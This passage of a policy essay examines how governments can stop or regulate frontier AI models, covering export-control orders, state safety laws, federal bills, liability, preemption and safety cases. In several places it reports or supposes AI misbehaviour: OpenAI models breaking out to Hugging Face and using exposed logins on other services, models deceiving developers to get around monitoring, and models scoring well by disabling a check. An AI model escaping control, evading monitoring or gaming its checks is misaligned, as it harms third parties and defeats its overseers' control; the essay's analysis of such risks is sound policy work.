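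De Mooy also wants a written decision, a right of appeal and automatic release if the review period runs out. Automatic release is the most debatable of these. If testers need 45 days and have only 30, it puts a possibly dangerous model on the market 15 days before they finish. Without it, a slow or hostile agency could hold back a safe model indefinitely. A new nuclear reactor cannot start until the regulator agrees, however long that takes, but the regulator has published its criteria and the owner can go to court. A rule that kept AI models off the market until they were approved would need similar protections.

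### Is it a licence?

On 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the supposedly voluntary programme was "de facto involuntary licensing". The right-leaning think tank complained that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do to qualify. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, reached the same conclusion. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray had warned in June that voluntary schemes tend to turn into standards that companies feel they must meet.

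The administration denies that companies need its permission to release AI models. After GPT-5.6 was cleared for release, a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone make release decisions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Yet a week earlier, Lutnick had posted that the Commerce Department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* reported.

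Licensing means that an authority must approve an activity before it starts. The Commerce Department's letter literally imposed a licence requirement, though only for foreigners and only after Fable was on sale. No law made OpenAI wait, but a request was probably enough, because OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its newest product, reportedly after refusing one. Critics who call this licensing are mostly right about these two releases. It is harder to tell whether there is now a lasting system, and we would learn most if a company refused a request and launched anyway.

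The critics worry about favouritism, starting with how trusted partners are chosen. De Mooy counted about 100 organisations with early access in August and found no published criteria for choosing them. If two competing software companies both have hidden flaws in their products and only one is a trusted partner, only the partner can repair its flaws weeks before criminals get a similar model. Just Security noted that the law firm A&O Shearman was already advising clients to approach agencies early to improve their chances of being chosen.

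The Center for American Progress imagined a president giving one political party early access to a model before an election, or delaying a model to help a rival company in which the president's family had invested. Its article did not claim that either had happened, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing if one did, because the list and the reasons are secret.

### Was the order against Fable legal?

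American export-control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. The department can impose the requirement on a single company by sending it a private "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and needs no public consultation. It has often done this with chips, and Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported that chip companies received such letters shortly before the broader export rule of October 2022.

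The Fable letter was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The legal difficulty is that a user in Canada who asks Fable a question receives only an answer, not the weights. For years the Commerce Department had treated access to software over the internet as a service not covered by export controls. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on the department's website.

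According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department's argument would be weak if it replied that a model's answers gradually release the technology because a foreign company can train its own model on a huge number of them. Under the department's own rules, potential access alone doesn't count as releasing a technology. The rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States also exclude finished programs, even though an expert can partly reconstruct the original code from them.

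Rozenshtein finds it more promising to argue that some answers, such as working code for an attack, might themselves be controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify cutting off every foreigner only if Fable's safeguards were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. The two sides disagreed about whether they were.

The letter had other problems. It relied partly on a rule about military and intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. In January, the House of Representatives had also passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the department didn't yet have that power.

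Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, leaving a court little to decide. The department, under this president or another, can therefore send another such letter without knowing whether it is lawful. Members of Congress have introduced bills that would give the government clearer power to stop a model.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

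The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after their dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The label is meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of military work. It didn't take any model off the market, but it threatened Anthropic's business with the government and its contractors.

Courts have disagreed about whether designating Anthropic a supply chain risk was lawful. By June a federal judge had found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center. In August a federal court in California ruled that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The two designations rest on different laws,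 so one can be valid even if the other is not. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. An army has good reason to worry that a supplier could change a system during an operation. But a developer needs the same ability to repair a dangerous flaw or switch a model off. If military customers insist that developers give it up, the fastest option in the table will not work on the models they buy.

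The dispute also made the Fable order look worse. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order and said it showed that the Pentagon had been right to remove Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reported speculation that the government was singling the company out. Allies of the administration denied any connection. The government may be right that Anthropic's product is dangerous, but having punished the company in February, it needs to show the evidence for its June finding if it wants people to believe it.

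### Chips and rented computing

Controls on chips act before a model exists. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese developers could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026). Because the licence is for the chips, the government seems to rely less on the disputed claim that using a computer remotely is an export.

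The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely. If that estimate is roughly right, the rule could delay each new generation of Moonshot's models by about six months, far longer than the restrictions on Fable or GPT-5.6 lasted.

Chip controls can't be limited to dangerous models. They slow down everything a developer does, including its safety research, and do nothing about models it has already trained. A developer can also learn to train equally capable models on fewer chips. So far the American government has aimed these controls at foreign competitors, and they give it no special power over an American company that buys its chips at home.

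Cloud providers could help stop or delay a dangerous model, since they can see when a customer rents enough chips for a very large training run. *Mapping AI Policy* notes that a Biden-era order, which the Trump administration repealed, included plans for providers to verify their customers' identities. A provider can still ask questions and refuse to serve a customer, but refusing means losing a large sale, and the customer can try another provider. Companies that own their data centres, such as Google, don't need to rent chips.

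### What the levers miss

The Fable letter would have achieved very little if Anthropic had published the model's weights on 9 June, because people could have made thousands of copies by 12 June. Moonshot has usually published the weights of its Kimi models. If Kimi K2.7 can find the same flaws as Fable did in Amazon's tests, the abilities that worried the government were available throughout the 19 days. Any check on a model with open weights has to come before publication, and the American government may have no way to require one for a foreign developer's model.

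A review before release misses what a model does while its developer is still testing it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face operated on the internet for four days and used exposed logins to get into at least four other services, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. OpenAI could have shut them down within hours, but only once somebody knew what they were doing. The government depends even more on being told, because it does not routinely see what happens on a developer's computers.

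Export controls restrict a company's internal use of a model slightly more than the review does, because they can bar foreign employees from using it. This may backfire, since many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals. The original order against Fable barred some of the people who might have helped to fix it, and the government took two weeks to exempt them.

De Mooy points out that even perfect reviews of individual models could miss dangers that arise when models work together. Companies increasingly connect several models, which call on one another and share tools and data. Suppose one model can find a flaw in a bank's software but refuses to write an attack, and another writes attack code when somebody describes the flaw. Each might pass a review alone, and a reviewer would not see the danger without testing them together.

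The federal government's fastest way to stop an AI model is also the easiest to misuse. A cabinet secretary shut off a product that, according to Anthropic, hundreds of millions of people could use, with a single letter that gave no specific reasons. In a real emergency, that speed could save many lives. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress would allow temporary restrictions, with public disclosure and a right to go to court. A law could let an official act immediately but have the order expire after, say, 14 days unless a judge extended it. Under that rule, the government would have had to defend its evidence against Fable before a judge by 26 June.

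A time limit would not prevent the opposite abuse, in which an official lets a dangerous model through because its developer has friends in government. That would be much harder to spot. Users noticed within hours when Fable disappeared, but nobody outside the review would know if someone had overruled testers who wanted to stop a model.

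## What can legislators require of AI developers?

Congress could give officials clear power to stop a dangerous model, so they no longer have to stretch export law to do it. Legislators can also act much earlier by making developers publish their safety plans, report accidents, let outsiders check their work and pay for the damage they cause. Three American states and the European Union already require some of this.

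The state laws are modest partly because a stricter bill failed. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and let the state sue them if they didn't. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Newsom signed one of them, SB 53, in September 2025.

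| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties start at $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same as California | Mostly frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | All providers; extra duties above 10^25 operations, or if the European Commission designates a model |
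| Risk the law addresses | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Much the same | Much the same | "Systemic risk": large-scale harm to health, safety, security, basic rights or society from highly capable models |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Developers must report them | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the EU's code of practice |
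| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No, though the code often calls for outside testing |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Between $1 million and $3 million | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; fines since August 2026 |

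The American fines are very small relative to the revenue of the companies that would pay them. A developer at the $500 million threshold takes in $1 million every 18 hours. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar, and at that rate it takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes. The EU's maximum fine for OpenAI would be about $600 million. In the hypothetical race described earlier between two companies, a fine had to exceed $26.5 billion before being careful was more profitable than rushing.

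Even a small fine can matter, because a company that breaks its own published safety rules gives customers a reason to leave and anyone it harms useful evidence in court. The European Commission can also tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing, which none of the three states can do.

### Publishing plans and reporting accidents

Disclosure laws turn a company's own promises into legal duties. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company promises in its framework to test for dangerous biological knowledge before every release and then skips the test, the state's attorney general can sue. The company may change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can still make weak promises, or publicly weaken strong ones as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

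*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute on the three state laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The law firm Akerman compares Illinois's law to securities law, which requires a company to tell investors the truth about its shares but doesn't require the shares to be a good investment. Disclosure is weaker protection in the case of AI, however, because a pandemic that a model helped to start could kill people who never used the model, whereas investors who ignore a warning lose their own money.

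Incident reports are meant to let officials learn from accidents before a worse one happens. The state laws define incidents too narrowly for that. In California, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test and the deception shows that the risk of catastrophe has clearly increased. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that it did not have to report the break-in.

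In June 2026 Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a federal draft, the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft's definition of an incident did not require actual harm, but it left out models that deceive their developers. A better law would cover such deception and still not require actual harm. The nuclear regulator learns much of what it knows about accidents from near misses, and the theft of a model is a very serious near miss even if nobody has used the model yet.

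### Who pays the auditor?

Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. The framework and audit duties both begin in January 2028, a year after the law takes effect (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

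New York's legislature passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiation in which the industry had a lot of influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

An auditor has a reason to be lenient if it wants the company it audits to hire it again. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticizes the fact that AI safety claims still rest on tests that companies run themselves or buy from testers they have chosen. Legislators could remove much of this problem by letting the regulator assign auditors and pay them from a common fund. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tried this with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some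 of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

AI audits have no equivalent of a smoke reading that can be rechecked, so the effect might be smaller. But the reform costs little, and there are so few large developers that a regulator could easily assign every auditor itself.

### Four federal proposals

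Congress has not passed any law of this kind. In September 2026 the Senate had several competing proposals, including a "kill switch" bill from John Kennedy and a ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators expected none of them to advance. The most detailed bills came in December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, and the table adds an older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025.

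| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (D) | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Reps. Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) | Sens. Josh Hawley (R) and Richard Blumenthal (D) |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Energy Department |
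| Before release | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | The developer needs approval | The model must meet government standards | The developer must take part in the testing programme |
| Main sanction | The government can block a dangerous model | No approval, no release | The Commerce Secretary can block a release; civil penalties | At least $1 million a day |

The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three December proposals, but its biggest weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt models would take effect almost at once, but if Congress passed the bill in July 2027, developers would not have to meet most of its requirements until January 2029. An agency needs time to hire testers and write standards, but developers can publish their frameworks and report incidents without waiting for either, so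 those duties could start within weeks.

Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, but President Trump can veto what they pass.

In September, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that other senators were negotiating a draft with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. That draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

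### Disclosure or approval?

A disclosure law lets a company release a model unless somebody stops it, whereas an approval law makes the company wait until a regulator approves it. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it often is with a new model.

Suppose developers want to release 20 frontier models in a year, one of which is dangerous, and the regulator's tests catch 80% of dangerous models but also wrongly flag 10% of safe ones:

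- Dangerous models stopped: 1 × 80% = 0.8
- Safe models held back: 19 × 10% = 1.9

The regulator would hold back more than two safe models for every dangerous one it stopped. That is justified if the dangerous model might have killed a million people and the safe ones arrive a month late, but not if the danger is a wave of online fraud and each delay lasts a year. Requiring approval therefore makes more sense for a short list of catastrophic abilities than for AI harms in general.

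The effectiveness of an approval rule also depends on the people who run it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this point about a plan that OpenAI published in June. Developers would have to submit models for testing before release, but the test could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead once the deadline had passed. If the testers at CAISI, a Commerce Department centre, were too busy to finish, the requirement would achieve very little. The institute added that the government might test models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier developers.

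Supporters of private verifiers expect competition to improve verification. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, wants a competitive market of verifiers who answer for real-world results, according to a statement published by Capitol Releases. But verifiers could compete by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* says the Great American AI Act gave verifiers a shield against liability, which would have made this problem worse.

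Another option is a body like FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said in July that the industry and the administration might soon agree on one. FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the business, which makes it much stronger than the voluntary accord that AI companies signed in September.

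### What the Constitution allows

An approval rule for AI may conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, meaning a rule that people must get official permission before they say or publish something. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, wanted to publish the code of an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government then loosened its rules, and the courts never settled the question.

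A company that publishes a model's weights could argue that it is in Bernstein's position. A company that keeps the weights and sells access has a weaker argument, because it looks more like a business offering a service. This is awkward for legislators because nobody can recall weights once they are published. The government would reply that it is regulating what a model can do, not the ideas it expresses. A court might well accept that argument for a model that can attack a power grid, but no court has settled the question for model weights.

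A law that lets regulators delay a model's release is more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge if it includes procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state could require films to be approved before they were shown only if the censor decided quickly, went to court itself to keep a film banned, and bore the burden of proof. A hold on a model that expires unless a judge extends it would follow the same pattern, and might survive even if a court treated the model as speech.

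Two other recent rulings affect how legislators should write these laws. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define hate speech and disinformation. A law that requires an AI developer to report test results is legally safer than one that requires it to give its opinions on controversial subjects. The same year, the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. If Congress lets an agency block models that are "unacceptably dangerous" without defining the phrase, judges will end up defining it, perhaps during an emergency.

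### Making developers pay for harm

Liability gives a developer a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care, which is hard when the evidence is on the company's computers and nobody agrees what reasonable care is. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face would have a clearer claim against OpenAI for the cost of the break-in. The rule would probably help less when a criminal uses a model to cause harm, because the criminal intended that harm.

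A company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed a way round this, which is to charge companies for small accidents that could easily have been huge. Suppose an escaped model does $50 million of damage, and a court finds that the same mistake had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The court would add:

0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

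The company would then pay for the risk it took, even though it got lucky. But somebody has to estimate the 1 in 1,000 figure, and the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be more than nine times the actual harm. In this example they would be 200 times the harm. Legislators could try to avoid that limit by setting the charge in advance as a fine, though courts can strike down excessive fines too.

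Congress could also make developers buy insurance, as it does with nuclear reactor owners. An insurer that might have to pay out $5 billion has good reason to inspect a company before covering it and to charge more if its security is poor. If no insurer would cover a model at any price, that could be a sign that the model is dangerous, although it might only mean that insurers had too little data.

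### Emergency halts and limits on pace

A law that gives officials emergency powers has to specify how much proof they need to use them. Anthropic has been circulating a draft bill in Congress, and Politico obtained a copy in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

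Requiring harm to be "imminent" could prevent officials from acting in time. Tests might show that a model can guide a beginner through eight months of work on a dangerous virus. Any deaths would be months away, and officials may not know of anyone who is trying, but once the developer has published the weights, it will be too late to act. A better test might be whether the harm would be severe and whether waiting would make it impossible to prevent.

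Limits on the pace of AI development go further, because they apply before anyone has found a particular model dangerous. Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI could make companies set and obey limits on how fast their models' abilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them, such as computing power. It could also require "meaningful human oversight" of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated research.

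Limits on inputs, such as computation, are easier to check than limits on abilities, but they don't restrict improvements in methods. Suppose a developer may at most double its computation each year, and better methods make each unit of computation three times as useful. Its models would still improve as if computation had grown sixfold. A limit on abilities would account for better methods, but companies would first have to agree on how to measure ability, and OpenAI and Anthropic already disagree about perplexity.

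Rules on AI that improves AI are also hard to define. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether they would cover a coding agent that improves part of a training process, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. AI already writes most of the leading developers' code, so a ban on all such help would stop their ordinary work. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has suggested first requiring developers to tell the government how they use AI to build new models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. Disclosure wouldn't slow developers down, but it would give legislators the facts they need to write a workable definition.

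### Models or companies?

Under most of these laws, whether a developer must comply depends on its models, usually on whether the compute used to train them exceeds a threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls under the EU's stricter rules but outside California's law. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains that the EU can also designate a smaller model for the stricter rules if it proves very capable. Critics of SB 1047 had warned that a fixed threshold would eventually cover routine models while missing small ones trained more efficiently.

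The Carnegie Endowment (2025) has suggested regulating the large companies that build the most powerful models, much as governments regulate banks and insurers rather than each loan or policy. A big practical advantage is that regulators could address company problems, such as weak security, careless internal use and pressure on safety staff, which can cause a disaster before any model is finished.

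Deciding which companies to include is harder. The three states use revenue to determine which companies have the main duties, and *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* points out a loophole in a similar federal threshold. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, could build a very powerful model before it sold anything. A threshold based on spending or computing power would cover it, but not a small group that downloads a published model and makes it more dangerous. A law on companies therefore still needs some rules about models.

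Some people would rather regulate the industries that use AI. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risk in those industries matters as much as managing frontier models, and that developers can't do everything alone. The argument is convincing for hospitals and power companies, whose regulators know their equipment far better than an AI agency would. But sector regulation doesn't help with criminals, who have no sector regulator, or with a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it.

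### One national law or fifty?

Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, has been the most bitter dispute. AI companies have wanted such a law, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI rules. The Great American AI Act proposed a narrower, three-year ban on state rules about how developers build models, but DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that it could still have overridden the three frontier laws. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican congressman, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

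Obernolte and Trahan then narrowed it again. The FRONTIER Act they introduced in July would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains. Trahan's December revision, which Obernolte has not joined, would leave stronger state laws in place, as would the MONITOR and SAFE bills. The SAFE bill's sponsors call it "a floor – not a ceiling" in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

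The best argument for a single national law is that a developer can't train a separate model for each state. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the farms were outside the state. An article in the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that AI is different, because farmers can afford to build some new pens for Californian customers but a second frontier model would cost a billion dollars. If one state passed a strict rule, people in every other state would therefore get the model built to comply with it. Developers might also challenge the rule under the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which limits how far a state can burden trade with other states.

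That argument is strong against state rules on what properties a model may have, but much weaker against the three comprehensive frontier safety laws that states have passed, because a company can publish one safety framework and send it to all three states. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2026) counts about 150 state AI laws in total, and says these three were probably designed to fit together.

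The content of the federal law matters more than the principle. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the Great American AI Act the best federal framework proposed by then, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. If Congress replaced those laws with weak national rules and did nothing for ten years, nobody could fix the rules in that time. Congress could reduce that danger by overriding a state duty only once an equivalent federal duty is in force. Because of the 18-month delay in the SAFE draft, immediate preemption would have left developers with fewer duties than they have today.

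### What the companies ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want federal rules, and neither joined the lobbying against Illinois's law. Their proposals are more cautious than their statements about the danger. OpenAI's plan requires a test but doesn't allow the result to block a release. OpenAI also wants developers to be liable for severe harm, but the Institute for Security and Technology notes that the plan states this as a single principle and leaves the details to others.

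Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their own evaluators, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. The evaluators would have to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the evaluators would not need a licence and that the government would have to prove the danger in court before blocking a model. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

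In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Under the draft, the government would have struggled to justify its June order against Fable, because it would have had to prove an imminent risk to 50 lives. Anthropic has a commercial interest in preventing another such order. But a law could require evidence and a judge without setting the standard of proof so high.

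Companies and their investors also spend heavily on elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million, which supports candidates who favour light regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. In their newsletter, Hashim and colleagues expect the industry to spend far more on the 2028 presidential election than it did on the 2026 midterms.

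For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, $100 million is a small expense. It would cover a hundred $1 million fines, but the company could easily earn it back if spending it prevented a law that would delay one major product by a few weeks.

### Do rules protect the largest companies?

When a large company supports regulation, its smaller rivals often suspect that it wants to keep them out. Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight* raised this concern about Illinois, where OpenAI and Anthropic could afford to comply more easily than smaller developers. If audits, lawyers and reports cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a company with $50 million would spend 40%.

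Something similar happened when the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that within a week, websites were using about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, and the market for those suppliers had become about 17% more concentrated. Google's market share grew relative to its competitors'.

The state laws avoid most of this by putting their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Training a frontier model also costs far more than an audit, so the audit will rarely keep a new competitor out. The objection is stronger against approval rules. A start-up with one product may run out of money during a three-month wait for permission that a company with many products could afford. Approval rules would also heavily burden developers that publish their weights, because they can't release a model to a few customers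 first and widen access later. Those developers provide much of the cheap competition to the largest companies.

Legislators can reduce the burden of mandatory testing on small developers by charging fees in proportion to revenue, setting deadlines for the regulator and requiring tests only for abilities that could cause a catastrophe. They can't remove the burden completely without exempting small developers, whose models could be as dangerous as those of large ones.

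## What should experts decide, and who checks them?

A law can require tests for catastrophic abilities, but somebody has to run the tests, interpret the results and decide whether the remaining danger is acceptable. The first two tasks take technical knowledge, while the last is political, although developers and testers now do much of it themselves.

Biologists and security researchers can answer factual questions far better than senators can, such as whether a model can guide a novice through making a virus or how many dangerous requests a filter stops. But elected bodies, or officials who answer to them, should decide whether to accept a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a million deaths in return for faster medical research, because that is a question of value. People who test models may know best whether the chance is 1 in 10,000, but that gives them no special right to decide what risk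 strangers should accept. In nuclear power, engineers estimated the risks, but the NRC's commissioners, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, chose the limit of 0.1%.

Scientists shouldn't decide the whole matter, even if legislators understand AI poorly and care most about the next election, because scientists disagree about values as much as anyone else does and voters can't remove them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mostly keeps to facts and, according to the law blog Inside Privacy, makes no specific policy recommendations. The governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned the series, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated its advisory panel, but Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the content.

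Facts and values are hard to separate in practice. The philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out in 1953 that a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must judge how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose testers can set a test to catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones, or to catch 95% and wrongly flag 30%. They can't choose between these settings on scientific grounds alone. A legislature could tell them to treat one missed dangerous model as equal to 50 safe models held back. If one model in 20 is dangerous, they should then choose the stricter setting, but if a missed model counts as only ten safe ones, they should choose the looser setting.

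### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1975 the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, the first full attempt to calculate the risk from American nuclear power. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. In a summary for the public, they estimated that a person had a 1 in 5 billion chance each year of dying in an accident at any of 100 reactors, compared with a 1 in 4,000 chance of dying in a car accident.

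The 1 in 5 billion figure included only people who would die soon after an accident. For the worst accident it considered, the team expected about 3,300 early deaths and 45,000 later deaths from cancer. The team chose which deaths to include in the comparison, but readers could easily mistake the result for a fact about reactor safety.

After complaints in Congress, the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In its 1978 report, the group praised the method and wanted the NRC to use it more, but found that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the estimate for core melts was too high or too low, and they called the summary a poor description of the study. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stopped treating the overall risk estimate as reliable.

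The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later. American commercial reactors had by then run for a total of roughly 500 years, so if the estimate was right, the chance of a melted core by then was only about 2.5%. The accident is a reason to doubt the estimate, though one accident can't prove it wrong. But the study had also warned that small leaks and operators' mistakes were a large part of the danger, while engineers had concentrated on the sudden break of a huge pipe. At Three Mile Island a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening, so the study's list of ways an accident could start was more useful than its overall estimate.

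The correction took about three years and depended on reviewers from outside the original team who could read the full calculations, and on members of Congress who kept asking questions. By contrast, outsiders reviewing an AI company's claims often see only part of the evidence.

### How a safety case works

In a safety case, a developer sets out a claim, the evidence for it and the assumptions that connect the two, so that reviewers can look for weak points. A good safety case also lists what would undermine the claim. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people.

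*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes four claims that Apollo Research is checking at OpenAI. Apollo tests models for hidden misbehaviour. In the claims, "subversion" means secretly working against the developer's intentions or controls. The claims could support a safety case for letting OpenAI's staff use a new model as a coding agent. The other columns are illustrative.

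| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training data and records of how graders scored the model | The records cover every stage at which the habit could form | Cases where the model scored well by disabling a check |
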